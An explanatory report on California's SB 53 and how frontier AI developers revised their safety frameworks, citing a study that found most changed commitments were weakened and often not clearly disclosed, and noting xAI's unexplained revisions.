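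Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Much of the framework's substance may not be new, but California can probably enforce the promises in it.

The content of the promises has not clearly improved. The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if a model approached a dangerous limit. SB 53 did not prevent this because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks.

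In the most detailed evidence available, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own explanation. To pass the study's strict test, the explanation had to make clear what changed and in which direction.

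| | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes not clearly disclosed | 60% | 67% |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% | 72% |

The first row covers only three revisions before SB 53 took effect and five after, so neither difference shows that the law made things better or worse. Zhu also used AI models for much of the coding and had no independent human coder. Still, if SB 53 had greatly improved how developers explain their changes, some sign of it should have appeared.

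Companies also failed to clearly disclose 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that they intended to hide anything. SB 53 requires only a justification for a material modification, which a company can give in general terms without listing what it removed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change, which would make a weakened commitment easier to spot before anyone relied on it.

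xAI did not offer even a general explanation. Zhu found no published account of any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 that made 44 material changes. If that document is the company's framework under SB 53, and xAI published no justification elsewhere within 30 days, it probably broke the law in a way that anyone could have noticed. California's attorney general has announced no case over it.
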